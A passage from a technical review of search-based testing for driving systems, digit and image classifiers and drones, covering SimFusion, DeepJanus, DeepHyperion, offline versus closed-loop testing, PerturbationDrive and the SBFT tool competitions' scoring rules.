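Almost all of that agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. For Autoware Mini, just 6.5% of the failures in the fast simulator also occurred in the slow one, and the fast simulator found 11.3% of the failures that occurred in the slow one. For FrenetiX, the figures were 9.3% and 25.4%. The fast simulator is therefore very unreliable for finding failures on its own.

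The simulators can disagree in two ways:

- A spurious failure fails in the fast simulator and passes in the slow one.
- A missed failure passes in the fast simulator and fails in the slow one.

A spurious failure wastes time. The search may spend a few generations on variations of it, but the tester reruns every reported failure in the slow simulator and finds the mistake. A missed failure is recorded as a pass, so the tester has no reason to rerun it. Its harmless score also steers the search away from similar scenarios, which may be failures too.

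The paper describes failures that the fast simulator misses as more common than failures that only it reports, but the paper's percentages imply the opposite. The slow simulator confirms a smaller share of the fast simulator's failures than the fast simulator finds of the slow simulator's. Both shares count the same failures, those found by both simulators, so the fast simulator must have reported more failures in total and therefore more unconfirmed failures than it missed.

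SimFusion trains a classifier on scenarios that have run in both simulators. The classifier estimates the probability that the two verdicts will agree on a new scenario, based on inputs such as the speeds and the distance at which the pedestrian starts walking. If the probability is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise it runs in the slow one. Raising this threshold would miss fewer failures but save less time.

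These are the average numbers of failures per search that the slow simulator confirmed, with the same time limit for every method:

| Scenario | Fast only | Slow only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Motorway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The surrogate in this comparison predicts the scores themselves and skips the simulation when the prediction's confidence is high. Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. SimFusion used 3,085 slow runs, 31% fewer than the 4,500 used by the slow-only search.

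Most of this improvement seems to come from mixing the two simulators rather than from the classifier that chooses between them. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a version that chooses the simulator at random, and SimFusion outperformed it by 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. They conclude that the gains come from learning where the slow simulator is needed. But by these figures, choosing at random would still find about 1.8 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone for Autoware Mini, and about 2.2 times as many for FrenetiX.

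Saved time cannot be the whole explanation either. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran fewer tests than the slow-only search (305 against 320) but found 38% more failures. Mixing scores from two simulators may happen to guide the search better, or keep it longer in regions where failures are dense. The paper does not separate these possibilities.

Sorokin and colleagues also checked for missed failures by rerunning a sample of the fast simulator's passing tests in the slow one. There, 20% of the pedestrian braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. About 1,000 of SimFusion's braking tests ran in the fast simulator, so it may have missed up to 200 failures over six searches, while finding nearly 1,500. That is acceptable for a team that wants many failures to fix, but not for one that wants to show that a system is safe, because a fifth of the braking passes in the sample were wrong.

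The classifier also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini. Spread over six searches, those hours raise the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the surrogate's 99.

### Does Pareto search cover the failures?

Most of the searches in this section use NSGA-II or a variant of it, so they rely on Pareto optimization. In a 2024 paper, *Can search-based testing with Pareto optimization effectively cover failure-revealing test inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati argued that Pareto search finds extreme cases but covers the failing region no better than random sampling. Nejati had co-supervised the thesis in which Ben Abdessalem developed the PeVi tests.

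When tests of the valet parking system are scored on distance and speed, for example, a collision at 3 m/s, the highest speed allowed, dominates every slower collision and every near miss. Once the search has found one, it can discard a collision at 1 m/s with a pedestrian who set off three seconds later, even though that collision may have a different cause. Random sampling doesn't favor faster collisions and covers large failing regions reasonably well, but it hardly covers small ones.

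Whether this matters depends on what the tests are for. One severe failure is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but an engineer who wants to know when it fails needs failures from the whole region. In the PeVi study, the car drove at 36 km/h or faster in every scenario that the search returned from PreScan. Slow cars may be safe, or fast cars may only get better scores, and a decision tree built from those scenarios cannot show which.

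Developers of search tools have partly accepted this point. Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues (2023) had already noted in *OpenSBT*, a framework for testing driving systems, that the best tests in a Pareto search do not necessarily reveal failures, and they added a separate check to identify those that do. SimFusion returns every failing test found during the search instead of only the final Pareto set. MultiSim rewards roads that differ from earlier ones and replaces some of the dominated tests with random ones.

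There is also some evidence that guided search can beat random sampling at finding varied failures. Guided search clearly did better in Sorokin's valet parking experiment, described earlier. But the experiment distinguished failures by their scores, so it does not show how much of the failing region in the input space the search covered.

The SimFusion paper grouped the failures from all its methods into clusters of similar behaviour. NSGA-II in the slow simulator alone reached between 60% and 83% of the clusters, and SimFusion reached between 88% and 100%. The clusters contain only failures that at least one of the searches found, so these percentages don't measure the share of all possible failures, and random sampling was not among the methods. The objection still stands for the final Pareto set. Checking whether it also holds for all the tests that a search runs would require a comparison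 with random sampling on a system whose failing region is already known.

### From simulators to real vehicles

All the failures counted so far happened in simulators. Autoware Mini also drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu, and FrenetiX drives a Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich, but the SimFusion tests ran only in simulation. PeVi's tests would be too dangerous to repeat on a road with a real pedestrian.

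Borg and colleagues argue that if a system's performance does not carry over to a second simulator, expecting it to carry over to the real world would be too optimistic. A system that performs well in both simulators may still fail in the real world, because both simulators can leave out the same thing.

*Reflections* describes a 2022 study by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella as a rare case in which researchers transferred simulator tests of a driving system to a physical vehicle, and reports that the study found major gaps between simulator and vehicle. Combining simulators may narrow such gaps. According to the MultiSim paper, Biagiola and colleagues found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a digital twin, a virtual copy of a vehicle, better than either did alone. However, the twin is itself a simulation, so this finding is not direct evidence about physical vehicles.

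*Reflections* cites work on drones by Mandrioli and colleagues, who compared tests on a model of the system, on the actual software, and on the software running on its hardware. The results differed notably, and the three kinds of test complemented one another in the faults they revealed. Hardware tests can therefore reveal faults that the simulator does not contain, as well as confirm failures found in simulation.

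## Image classifiers: when the generated picture is no longer a fair test

A classifier names what a picture shows, such as a digit or a pedestrian. If a test records only whether the answer was right, the search has no slope to follow, as with a flag in a program. But most classifiers also output a score for every possible answer. These scores change gradually as the picture changes, so testers can build a fitness function from them.

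### The margin

A network that reads handwritten digits outputs ten scores that add up to 1, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. The usual fitness function is the margin:

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

Suppose a search starts from a picture of a 5 and gradually bends the lower curve until it closes (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Score for 5 | Best rival | Margin |
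|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.06 (for 6) | 0.84 |
| Curve half closed | 0.55 | 0.40 (for 6) | 0.15 |
| Curve almost closed | 0.42 | 0.53 (for 6) | −0.11 |

The network classifies the first two pictures correctly, but the second is much closer to a mistake. The search keeps the pictures with the lowest margins and changes them further.

A negative margin guarantees that the network's answer differs from the label, much as negative robustness guarantees that the formula is violated, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is still right. The third margin indicates an error only if the picture still shows a 5. If closing the curve has turned the 5 into a 6, the network is right, but the search still records a failure.

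Test generators start from a labelled picture and assume that their changes are too small to alter what it shows. This assumption is hard to avoid because nobody has labelled the generated picture.

### DeepJanus: pairs on either side of the boundary

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar inputs where the system gets one right and the other wrong. For a good digit classifier, these pairs should appear only where the digits have become hard for anyone to read.

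DeepJanus traces each digit as a set of smooth curves, moves the points that control the curves, and turns the result back into a small grey picture. The output therefore looks like pen strokes and has no speckled pixels. The search gives each pair two scores:

- The first is the product of the two margins. Margins of 0.84 and 0.15 give 0.126, and the search tries to reduce this. Once one margin is negative and the other positive, the score is fixed at −1. If the network misreads both pictures, the product is positive again, so the search pulls the pair back towards the boundary.
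- The second rewards a pair for being unlike the pairs already found, and penalises it if its own two pictures are far apart.

Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of one digit classifier, a good one with 99.11% accuracy and a poor one with 84.34%. For each version, they took 90 pictures it had misread and asked people what digit they saw. People saw the intended digit in 82 of the poor classifier's pictures but in only 69 of the good one's. They were also much less sure about the pictures from the good classifier.

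About 23% of the good classifier's apparent failures were therefore unfair, compared with 9% for the poor one, as Goodhart's law would predict. A better classifier leaves fewer fair failures to find, so a search that keeps lowering the margin ends up with more unfair ones.

The effect was much stronger for a lane-keeping car in a simulator. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its tightest curve met American design guidelines, which recommend a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 mph. The search found 142 failing roads for a well-trained car and 229 for a poorly trained one. Only 1 of the 142 was valid, against 56 of the 229. The poorly trained car therefore had about 1.6 times as many failing roads in total, but 56 times as many valid ones.

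Riccio and Tonella also measured how far the misread digits were from a standard printed digit, expecting a larger distance for the better classifier. The averages were 10.60 and 10.33. The difference was statistically significant but under 3%, even though the classifiers' error rates differed by a factor of more than 17. Human judgments were more informative. Where two people agreed on which of two digits was easier to read, they picked the poor classifier's digit in 77 of 81 cases.

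### DeepHyperion: a map of failures

An engineer who wants to fix a classifier also needs to know what kinds of picture it gets wrong. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) arranges the tests on a grid. One axis might be how bold the strokes are and the other how broken they are. Each cell holds the picture with the lowest margin found so far for that combination.

At each step, the search picks a filled cell at random, changes its picture slightly, and works out which cell the new picture belongs in. The new picture goes in that cell if the cell is empty or if the picture already there has a higher margin. Choosing cells at random keeps the search from concentrating around its best results.

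People chose the features. Three of the researchers rated 630 digits for boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, then looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The number of light pixels correlated fairly well with boldness (0.67), and the gaps between strokes correlated very well with discontinuity (0.90). No formula matched smoothness, which the raters also often disagreed about, so the researchers dropped it.

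In one hour on pictures of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found an average of 1,163 to 7,292 misread pictures, depending on which two features it used. DeepJanus found 43, and DLFuzz, which adds noise to the pixels, found 111. DeepJanus found fewer partly because it rejects pairs that are too similar to those it already has.

These totals also count every picture the classifier misreads, whether or not a person would still call it a 5. To fill the map, the search has to generate pictures at the map's edges, where strokes may be too thick or too broken for anyone to read. The map is more useful for finding cells where the classifier misreads most pictures. An engineer can look at a few pictures from such a cell and judge whether they are fair tests.

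### What people saw in the pictures

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied how often generated pictures stop being fair tests by asking 220 people. They distinguished two ways a picture can go wrong. A picture is invalid if it no longer shows anything the classifier is meant to recognise, such as a scribble given to a digit reader. A valid picture may still no longer match its original label, such as a 5 that has become a clear 6.

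They ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every starting picture showed a 5 or a pizza, and the classifier misread every generated picture. Two people judged each one, and the study dropped those on which they disagreed. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of pictures that were valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid pictures that kept their label:

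| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Input to a generative model | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

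Most pictures were valid, but many no longer matched their original label. The worst case was Sinvad on house numbers. People recognised a house number in 90% of its pictures, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, a 5. Only about 8% of its reported failures were therefore fair tests, and in many of the rest the network may have been right.

The house-number figures are less certain than the others because the pictures are small and blurry, and the two judges disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of them. The photograph column is based on only 20 pictures per generator.

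Because human judges are slow and cost money, Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each is a network trained to compress and rebuild the same kind of pictures the classifier was trained on. If a validator rebuilds a new picture badly, it rejects the picture as too unlike the training pictures. The validators accepted 84% of the pictures, and their verdicts matched human judgments 78% of the time.

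The validators wrongly rejected some images and wrongly accepted others. DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines, and the validators accepted at most 1% of these, although people judged 61% of them valid. The validators also accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, including those that people saw as a patchwork of unrelated parts.

Neither validator checks the label, which is a bigger problem for testers. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, so a team relying on them would have kept a test set in which more than nine out of ten failures were unfair.

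### Do better generative models help?

Generative models have improved a lot since then, and more realistic pictures might be fairer tests. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion. Each turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search changes the numbers and uses the margin on the resulting picture as its fitness function. Only the generative model differed between versions of the search.

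Each version made 100 starting pictures per task and used those that the classifier read correctly. The tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and teddy bears and pizzas from ImageNet. In total, 364 people judged the results, again two per picture. These are the numbers of misread pictures when the search took larger steps, followed by how many of them were valid and kept their label:

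| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 36 | 96 → 42 | 87 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 8 | 83 → 15 | 95 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 4 | 69 → 5 | 87 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 → 9 | 85 → 23 | 87 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 → 15 | 99 → 44 | 73 → 63 |

In every version, the search met its own measure of success, a misread picture, for at least 97% of the usable starting pictures. The table's counts add up to 1,104 misread pictures, and people confirmed 363 of them (33%) as fair. Smaller steps raised the share only slightly, to 38%, and produced fewer fair failures overall.

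On house numbers, the least useful model scored highest. Diffusion produced the most misread pictures but the fewest fair ones. For photographs, it was clearly the best choice. One likely reason for the difference is that a short stroke can turn one digit into another, while a picture of a pizza can change a lot and still show a pizza. The ImageNet classifier was also the weakest of the four, with 75% accuracy, which leaves more fair failures to find.

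Diffusion was also slower, taking nearly two seconds per ImageNet picture compared with about 0.02 seconds for the GAN, although it needed fewer rounds of search.

### Neuron coverage

Before most of these tools existed, researchers tried to adapt code coverage to networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. DeepXplore (2017) and DLFuzz search for pictures that both fool the network and raise this share. Researchers hoped that a network would deserve more trust if tests had activated most of its neurons without exposing a mistake.

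The comparison with code is weak because code in an uncovered branch never ran, whereas an uncovered neuron's output was still calculated for every picture and used by later layers, even when it was below the threshold.

These studies also give little reason to trust neuron coverage. Riccio and Tonella cite work by Dola and colleagues showing that invalid pictures affect it, so coverage can change because of pictures the network was never meant to handle. In the 2020 study, the distance measure failed to separate the good digit classifier from the poor one when DLFuzz supplied the pictures. But this result reflects DLFuzz as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of its coverage goal.

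Zohdinasab and colleagues raise the practical objection that developers can't tell from a coverage report what about the input caused a mistake. Researchers also proposed surprise coverage, which measures how unusual the network's activity is compared with its activity on the training data. Newer studies still include DeepXplore and DLFuzz, but mainly as baselines. The 2024 comparison of generative models uses only the margin.

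### When a small error puts the car off the road

Even when a generated picture is a fair test, a network's mistake on it may not put the car in danger. In the braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, the classifier missed the car ahead in several runs that ended safely. Conversely, errors that look negligible in single pictures sometimes add up to a failure.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that steer a car from camera images. They tested each network on 90 simulated scenarios in two ways. In the stored-image test, the network saw pictures recorded along the correct path, and the score was its average steering error. In the closed-loop test, the network drove the simulated car, and the score was the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane.

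To compare the two, they needed a steering error that corresponds to a dangerous departure, which they set at about 1 m. A car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, their allowance for a driver's reaction. If it heads 2.5° off course over that distance, it ends up about 1 m to the side, so they made 2.5° the limit for the average error. Adding up their results for the three networks gives:

| | Car stayed within about 1 m | Car strayed further |
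|---|---|---|
| Average error below 2.5° | 44 | 150 |
| Average error of 2.5° or more | 2 | 74 |

The stored-image test and the driving test disagreed in 45.5% to 63.3% of scenarios, depending on the network. In nearly every disagreement, the network did well on the stored images but the car left its path. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre.

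Drift like this can't show up on stored images, because the next picture always comes from the correct path, whatever the network predicted. In a closed loop, a small steering error moves the car slightly, so the next picture comes from a slightly wrong position, and the errors can build up. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) makes the similar point that nobody can trace in advance how small prediction errors lead to a failure.

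Ul Haq and colleagues emphasise that large errors on stored images led to unsafe driving, which happened in 74 of 76 cases (97%). But these networks drove badly in general, and the car also strayed too far in 77% of the scenarios with small errors. A good result on stored images was therefore almost no reassurance that the car would drive safely.

The figures depend on the 2.5° limit, but Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it still leaves many disagreements. They also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which the stored-image test would be enough, since it needs fewer resources. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time.

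### PerturbationDrive: altering the camera image while the car drives

One response is to alter the pictures during the drive and score what the car does. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, took 38 image alterations from earlier research, such as noise, blur, artificial snow and swapped colours. They removed those that made the scene impossible to drive in, such as turning the picture upside down, and applied the rest at five strengths.

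They tested two networks. SegFormer labels each pixel of a stored image as road, car and so on. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. DAVE-2 steered and controlled the speed of a car on ten roads in two simulators. These are some of the averages over the five strengths:

| Change to the image | SegFormer overlap | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
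|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Swapped colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

Scattered pixels lowered SegFormer's score about as much as any other change in the study but hardly affected DAVE-2's driving. Snow barely changed SegFormer's score but stopped DAVE-2 from finishing most roads in the Udacity simulator. Because the two networks do different jobs, this is weaker evidence than the paired comparison by Ul Haq and colleagues. It still shows that a tester can't rank these changes on stored images and expect the same order in driving tests.

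No ordinary camera produces swapped colours, so a failure on such an image is weak evidence of how often the car would fail in use. Such images may still help with training. After further training on altered images, DAVE-2 completed 57% of its test roads in simulated fog, up from 14%, and 78% in rain, up from 42%. Some of that gain probably came from the extra training roads, since its result in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%.

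*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) adds a search to the software from this benchmark. Each test has four numbers: how many turns the road has, how sharply it curves, which change to apply to the image, and how strongly to apply it. The type of change is a problem for a search because types such as blur and snow have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked the changes by how much they harmed DAVE-2's driving in 2,450 runs (49 changes at five strengths on ten roads), so that the search can move up or down the ranking.

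The ranking gives the search an order, but changes ranked close together can be very different. In Udacity, swapped colours and a shifted image rank close together in the benchmark, with 24% and 20% of roads completed, but they probably cause failures for different reasons. The order also differs between simulators. Altering the contrast is fairly harmless in Udacity but is one of the worst changes in Donkey Car. A different network could need a new ranking, and making one already involves testing every change on ten roads.

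The search uses NSGAII-DT, the decision-tree method from the pedestrian-warning study, with four scores. It maximises the car's average and greatest distances from the lane centre and the time until it fails, and it minimises an indicator based on whether the run timed out or ended unsuccessfully. Maximising the time to failure is odd for a search meant to find failures, because a car that leaves the road after 25 seconds scores better than one that leaves after two. A car that never fails might score better still, depending on how the tool handles that case.

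Leonhard and colleagues report no results from this search, so the evidence on how well such changes expose failures still comes from the 2025 benchmark. With the default settings, a full search could take up to 7,500 30-second runs, or about 62 hours of simulated driving.

PerturbationDrive limits the strength of each change before the search begins, to keep the pictures fair. For changes that treat each frame separately, such as noise or blur, three people increased the strength until they could no longer tell from the picture how to drive, and the tool's maximum is just below that point. Moving effects, such as falling rain or drifting smoke, have no such readability limit, and their maximum is full visibility of the effect. Setting limits in advance takes much less work than asking people about every failing test. But a search that rewards bad driving will tend towards the strongest changes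 allowed, where the pictures are hardest to read, so its results depend heavily on the limits. The tool also has a simpler mode that starts each change at its lowest strength and increases it until the car first fails. For each road, this gives the tester the mildest setting at which the car failed, which is the failing picture a person is most likely to be able to read.

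## Two testing competitions: roads for cars and obstacles for drones

Each year, research teams enter programs that generate tests in competitions at the workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT). In one track the tests are roads for a simulated car, and in another they are obstacles for a simulated drone. The organisers rank the programs with a scoring rule that defines what makes one test better than another. Like a fitness function, this rule is a proxy. Several teams build tools to score well on it, so the results give a good idea of what it rewards.

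### Leaving the lane

In the car track, a tool places points on a map and the software joins them into a road. The car has to drive from the first point to the last without leaving the right-hand lane. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) requires that a road not cross itself, not have overly sharp turns, and fit on the 200 m by 200 m map. A program can check these conditions before the simulation starts, which is much easier than deciding whether a distorted digit is still a 5.

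The oracle is the out-of-bounds measure, which is the share of the car that lies outside its lane. A test fails when this share exceeds a tolerance. The 2023 competition tested two driving systems with very different tolerances:

| | BeamNG.AI | DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| How it drives | Knows the whole road in advance | Steers from camera images |
| Speed limit | 70 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Tolerance | 0.85 | 0.1 |
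| How far a 1.8 m wide car can cross the line, if parallel to it | 1.53 m | 0.18 m |

Biagiola and colleagues explain that DAVE-2 drives more slowly, so they used a lower tolerance to trigger failures. As a result, a car doing 70 km/h with half its body in the oncoming lane passes, while one doing 25 km/h with little more than a tyre over the line fails. The lower tolerance makes sense for a competition, which needs some failures to count, but it measures danger poorly. The measure is also the same for both sides of the lane, although one side is grass and the other is the oncoming lane. The simulation has no other traffic, so this difference never matters there.

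Six tools took part. These are their average results per three-hour run:

| Tool | Valid roads | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Failures, DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 96% | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 95–97% | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 53–54% | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 100% | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 98–99% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

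The final score is meant to reward variety in the failures a tool finds. Each failure falls into a cell of a grid defined by four features: how many directions the road covers, its sharpest bend, how much the steering varied, and how close the car drove to the edge of the lane. Each feature has ten intervals, so the grid has 10,000 cells. For each driving system, a tool's score is the number of cells it filled in a run, divided by the number that all the tools filled in all their runs.

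With so many cells, two failures rarely share one unless there are many failures. The tools found about 73 failures of DAVE-2 in total, and CRAG's average of 6 per run is 8.2% of those. Its published coverage is 8.5%, so for DAVE-2 the variety score is little more than a count of failures. Comparing the scores with the failure counts also suggests that the columns for the two systems are swapped in the published ranking table. In that table, most of WOGAN's third-place score comes from DAVE-2, although WOGAN found hardly any failures of that system. The final scores are sums of the two columns, so a swap would not change the ranking.

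### From generating roads to ordering them

The car track later turned to regression testing, where a team already has a large set of tests and wants to rerun only the most useful ones. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) asked for tools that select tests and received one. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026) asked for tools that order all the tests so that the failing ones run first. They took the tests from a collection of 32,580 finished simulations and again received one entry, ITEP4SDC.

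The main score depends on the positions of the failing tests:

score = 1 − (sum of their positions) ÷ (number of tests × number of failing tests) + 1 ÷ (2 × number of tests)

If two tests out of four fail, running them first gives a score of 1 − 3/8 + 1/8 = 0.75, and running them last gives 0.25. ITEP4SDC averaged 0.79 and a random order averaged 0.50. The first failure came after an average of 55 seconds of simulated driving with ITEP4SDC, compared with 146 seconds with a random order. But ITEP4SDC ordered only 5,941 of the 41,600 sets of tests it received, and its averages leave out the rest.

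Ordering tests makes the choice of oracle matter more. This kind of research usually uses the out-of-bounds measure as its oracle, so a tool that puts likely failures first is predicting which cars will leave their lane. Tests in which the car drives dangerously but stays in its lane go last, and a team short of time may never run them.

### How fifty people rated the same drives

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) describe two such drives in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*. In the first, a car in the CARLA simulator crosses a red light without stopping, and the test passes because the car stayed in its lane. They add that it is unclear whether the light was already red or changed just as the car went past, since the out-of-bounds measure checks only one moment at a time. In the second, a car in the BeamNG simulator passes the test even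 though it ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h and heads towards solid posts.

They showed 50 participants drives in both simulators to find out how often people disagree with the verdict. Participants watched first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each setting, they rated one drive without obstacles and one with them, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In one part of the study, participants could also control the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered.

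The table gives the chance that a random rating from the first group is higher than a random rating from the second, counting ties as half. If the groups did not differ, this chance would be 50%.

| Comparison | Chance of a safer rating |
|---|---|
| Passing tests against failing tests | 66% |
| Failing tests, without obstacles against with | 71% |
| Passing tests, without obstacles against with | 56% (not significant) |
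| Participant controls the speed, against no control | 60% |

The verdict therefore partly matches people's judgments, but a 66% chance leaves a lot of overlap. Among failing tests, whether there was anything to hit made a large difference. One participant would not call a drive across the grass safe, but did not consider it very unsafe because nothing there was a threat. The out-of-bounds measure gives that drive the same verdict as one that leaves the road and hits an obstacle. Participants also commented on things the measure does not cover, such as a car that did not stop at stop signs. These results compare whole groups of tests, so they don't show how people would rate the red-light drive.

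Perceived safety is also a proxy. People felt safer when they controlled the speed, which may be partly justified, since they could slow down before a bend. But part of the effect may be the comfort of having a control, and a tester would not want an oracle to pass a car for that reason. Most participants (37 of 50) also worked in or studied computer science. The headset made no significant difference to the safety ratings.

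Participants rated realism once per simulator rather than once per drive, so the study can't show whether failing tests look less realistic than passing ones. Their comments were mostly about how objects looked, with 32 positive remarks and 14 negative ones. Participants aged 18 to 30 gave realism ratings 17% higher than older participants did. Birchler and colleagues conclude that testers need safety metrics that fit human judgement better, but they don't propose any.

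### Boxes in the path of a drone

The drone track began in 2024. A simulated drone flies a route between fixed waypoints, and a tool places up to four boxes in its way. The boxes must stand on the ground inside a marked area, be taller than the drone's flight height, and not overlap. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) count a flight as unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 m of a box.

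The system under test is PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to the open-source autopilot PX4. The autopilot sends it the next points on the route, and it moves any point that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. It is vision-based but has no learned components. According to PX4's project page, it estimates depth by matching blocks of pixels between the two images from a stereo camera. It then plans with a vector field histogram, a method that sorts nearby obstacles by direction and looks for a free direction. In this track, only some of the tools that generate the tests use machine learning.

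PX4 also marks the project as currently unmaintained, so failures found in it are more useful for comparing tools than for making drones safer.

The 1.5 m limit comes from an earlier study, which based it on the size of the drone. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, explain that the drone needs some room in case of a sudden change such as a gust of wind. But for their own study of more than 5,000 simulated flights, they labelled safety by hand because they considered a fixed limit less precise. They also studied flights in which the drone repeatedly changed its planned route. Between 50% and 74% of these uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state, depending on the data set. The competition would give no points for the rest, in which the drone flew erratically without getting into danger.

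### The scoring formula

Each flight earns points for the drone's smallest distance from a box:

| Smallest distance | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 m | 5 |
| 0.25 m to under 1 m | 2 |
| 1 m to under 1.5 m | 1 |
| 1.5 m or more | 0 |

The organisers fly each test five times, average the points, and calculate:

test score = average points × 10 ÷ (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes)

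A drone that passes a box at 0.24 m earns 5 points, and one that passes at 0.26 m earns 2. For a five-minute flight with two boxes, that gives 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 and 20 ÷ 20 = 1. Going from two boxes to four divides the score by four if everything else stays the same, because the formula squares the number of boxes. Here are the scores for other five-minute flights:

| Boxes | 0.24 m | 0.26 m | 1.4 m |
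|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A test in which the drone passes a single box at 1.4 m scores nearly twice as much as one in which it almost touches one of three boxes. Simple tests are easier to understand and, as Khatiri and colleagues note about layouts with two boxes, easier to set up in the real world. Short flights also save simulation time. These are advantages for the testers, but the formula lets a simpler or shorter test make up, at a fixed rate, for putting the drone in less danger.

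Averaging over repeated flights softens the jump at 0.25 m, because the flights differ. If three flights pass at 0.24 m and two at 0.26 m, the average is 3.8 points. But the score is constant between 0.26 m and 0.99 m, so a tool that used it as a fitness function would get no guidance in that range. The actual distance is a better guide, and a tool can read it from the flight log.

Speed does not affect the score, so a tool earns the same 5 points whether the drone hovers 0.2 m from a wall or flies into it at full speed. The tool earns no points if the drone waits at a safe distance until the 500-second limit runs out, even though the drone has failed its mission.

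### Why the rules forbid walls

The rules require the mission to stay physically possible. A layout is invalid if the drone cannot get through without breaking the safety limit, for example because a long wall blocks the route.

Without this rule, tools could earn points from any drone, however good. Suppose a tool builds a wall across the only route and leaves a gap of 1.9 m. Even a drone that flies through the exact middle passes both sides at 0.95 m, which earns 2 points. Any gap narrower than 3 m guarantees at least 1 point if the drone has to use it. The best strategy for a tool would then be to build narrow gaps, and the failures it produced would reveal nothing about the avoidance software.

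The rule plays the same role in the drone track as the requirement that a generated picture still match its label, but it is easier to check. A program could enlarge every box by 1.5 m on each side and test whether any route remains. Khatiri and colleagues mention checking the area and the size of the boxes, but don't describe such a test. It would also be limited, because it would use the full map, while the drone's camera captures only what is in front of it.

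### The 2024 ranking

Seven tools competed on six missions. One of the tools was Surrealist, an existing method that served as the baseline. Each tool could simulate up to 200 layouts per mission.

| Tool | Boxes per test | Tests submitted | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | 3 | 414 | 53.69 |
| TUMB | 1–4 | 707 | 52.00 |
| CAMBA | 2 | 234 | 41.11 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | 2 | 83 | 21.31 |
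| AmbieGen | 1–4 | 358 | 18.47 |
| Surrealist | 2 | 43 | 9.67 |
| TAIiST | 2–4 | 88 | 5.81 |

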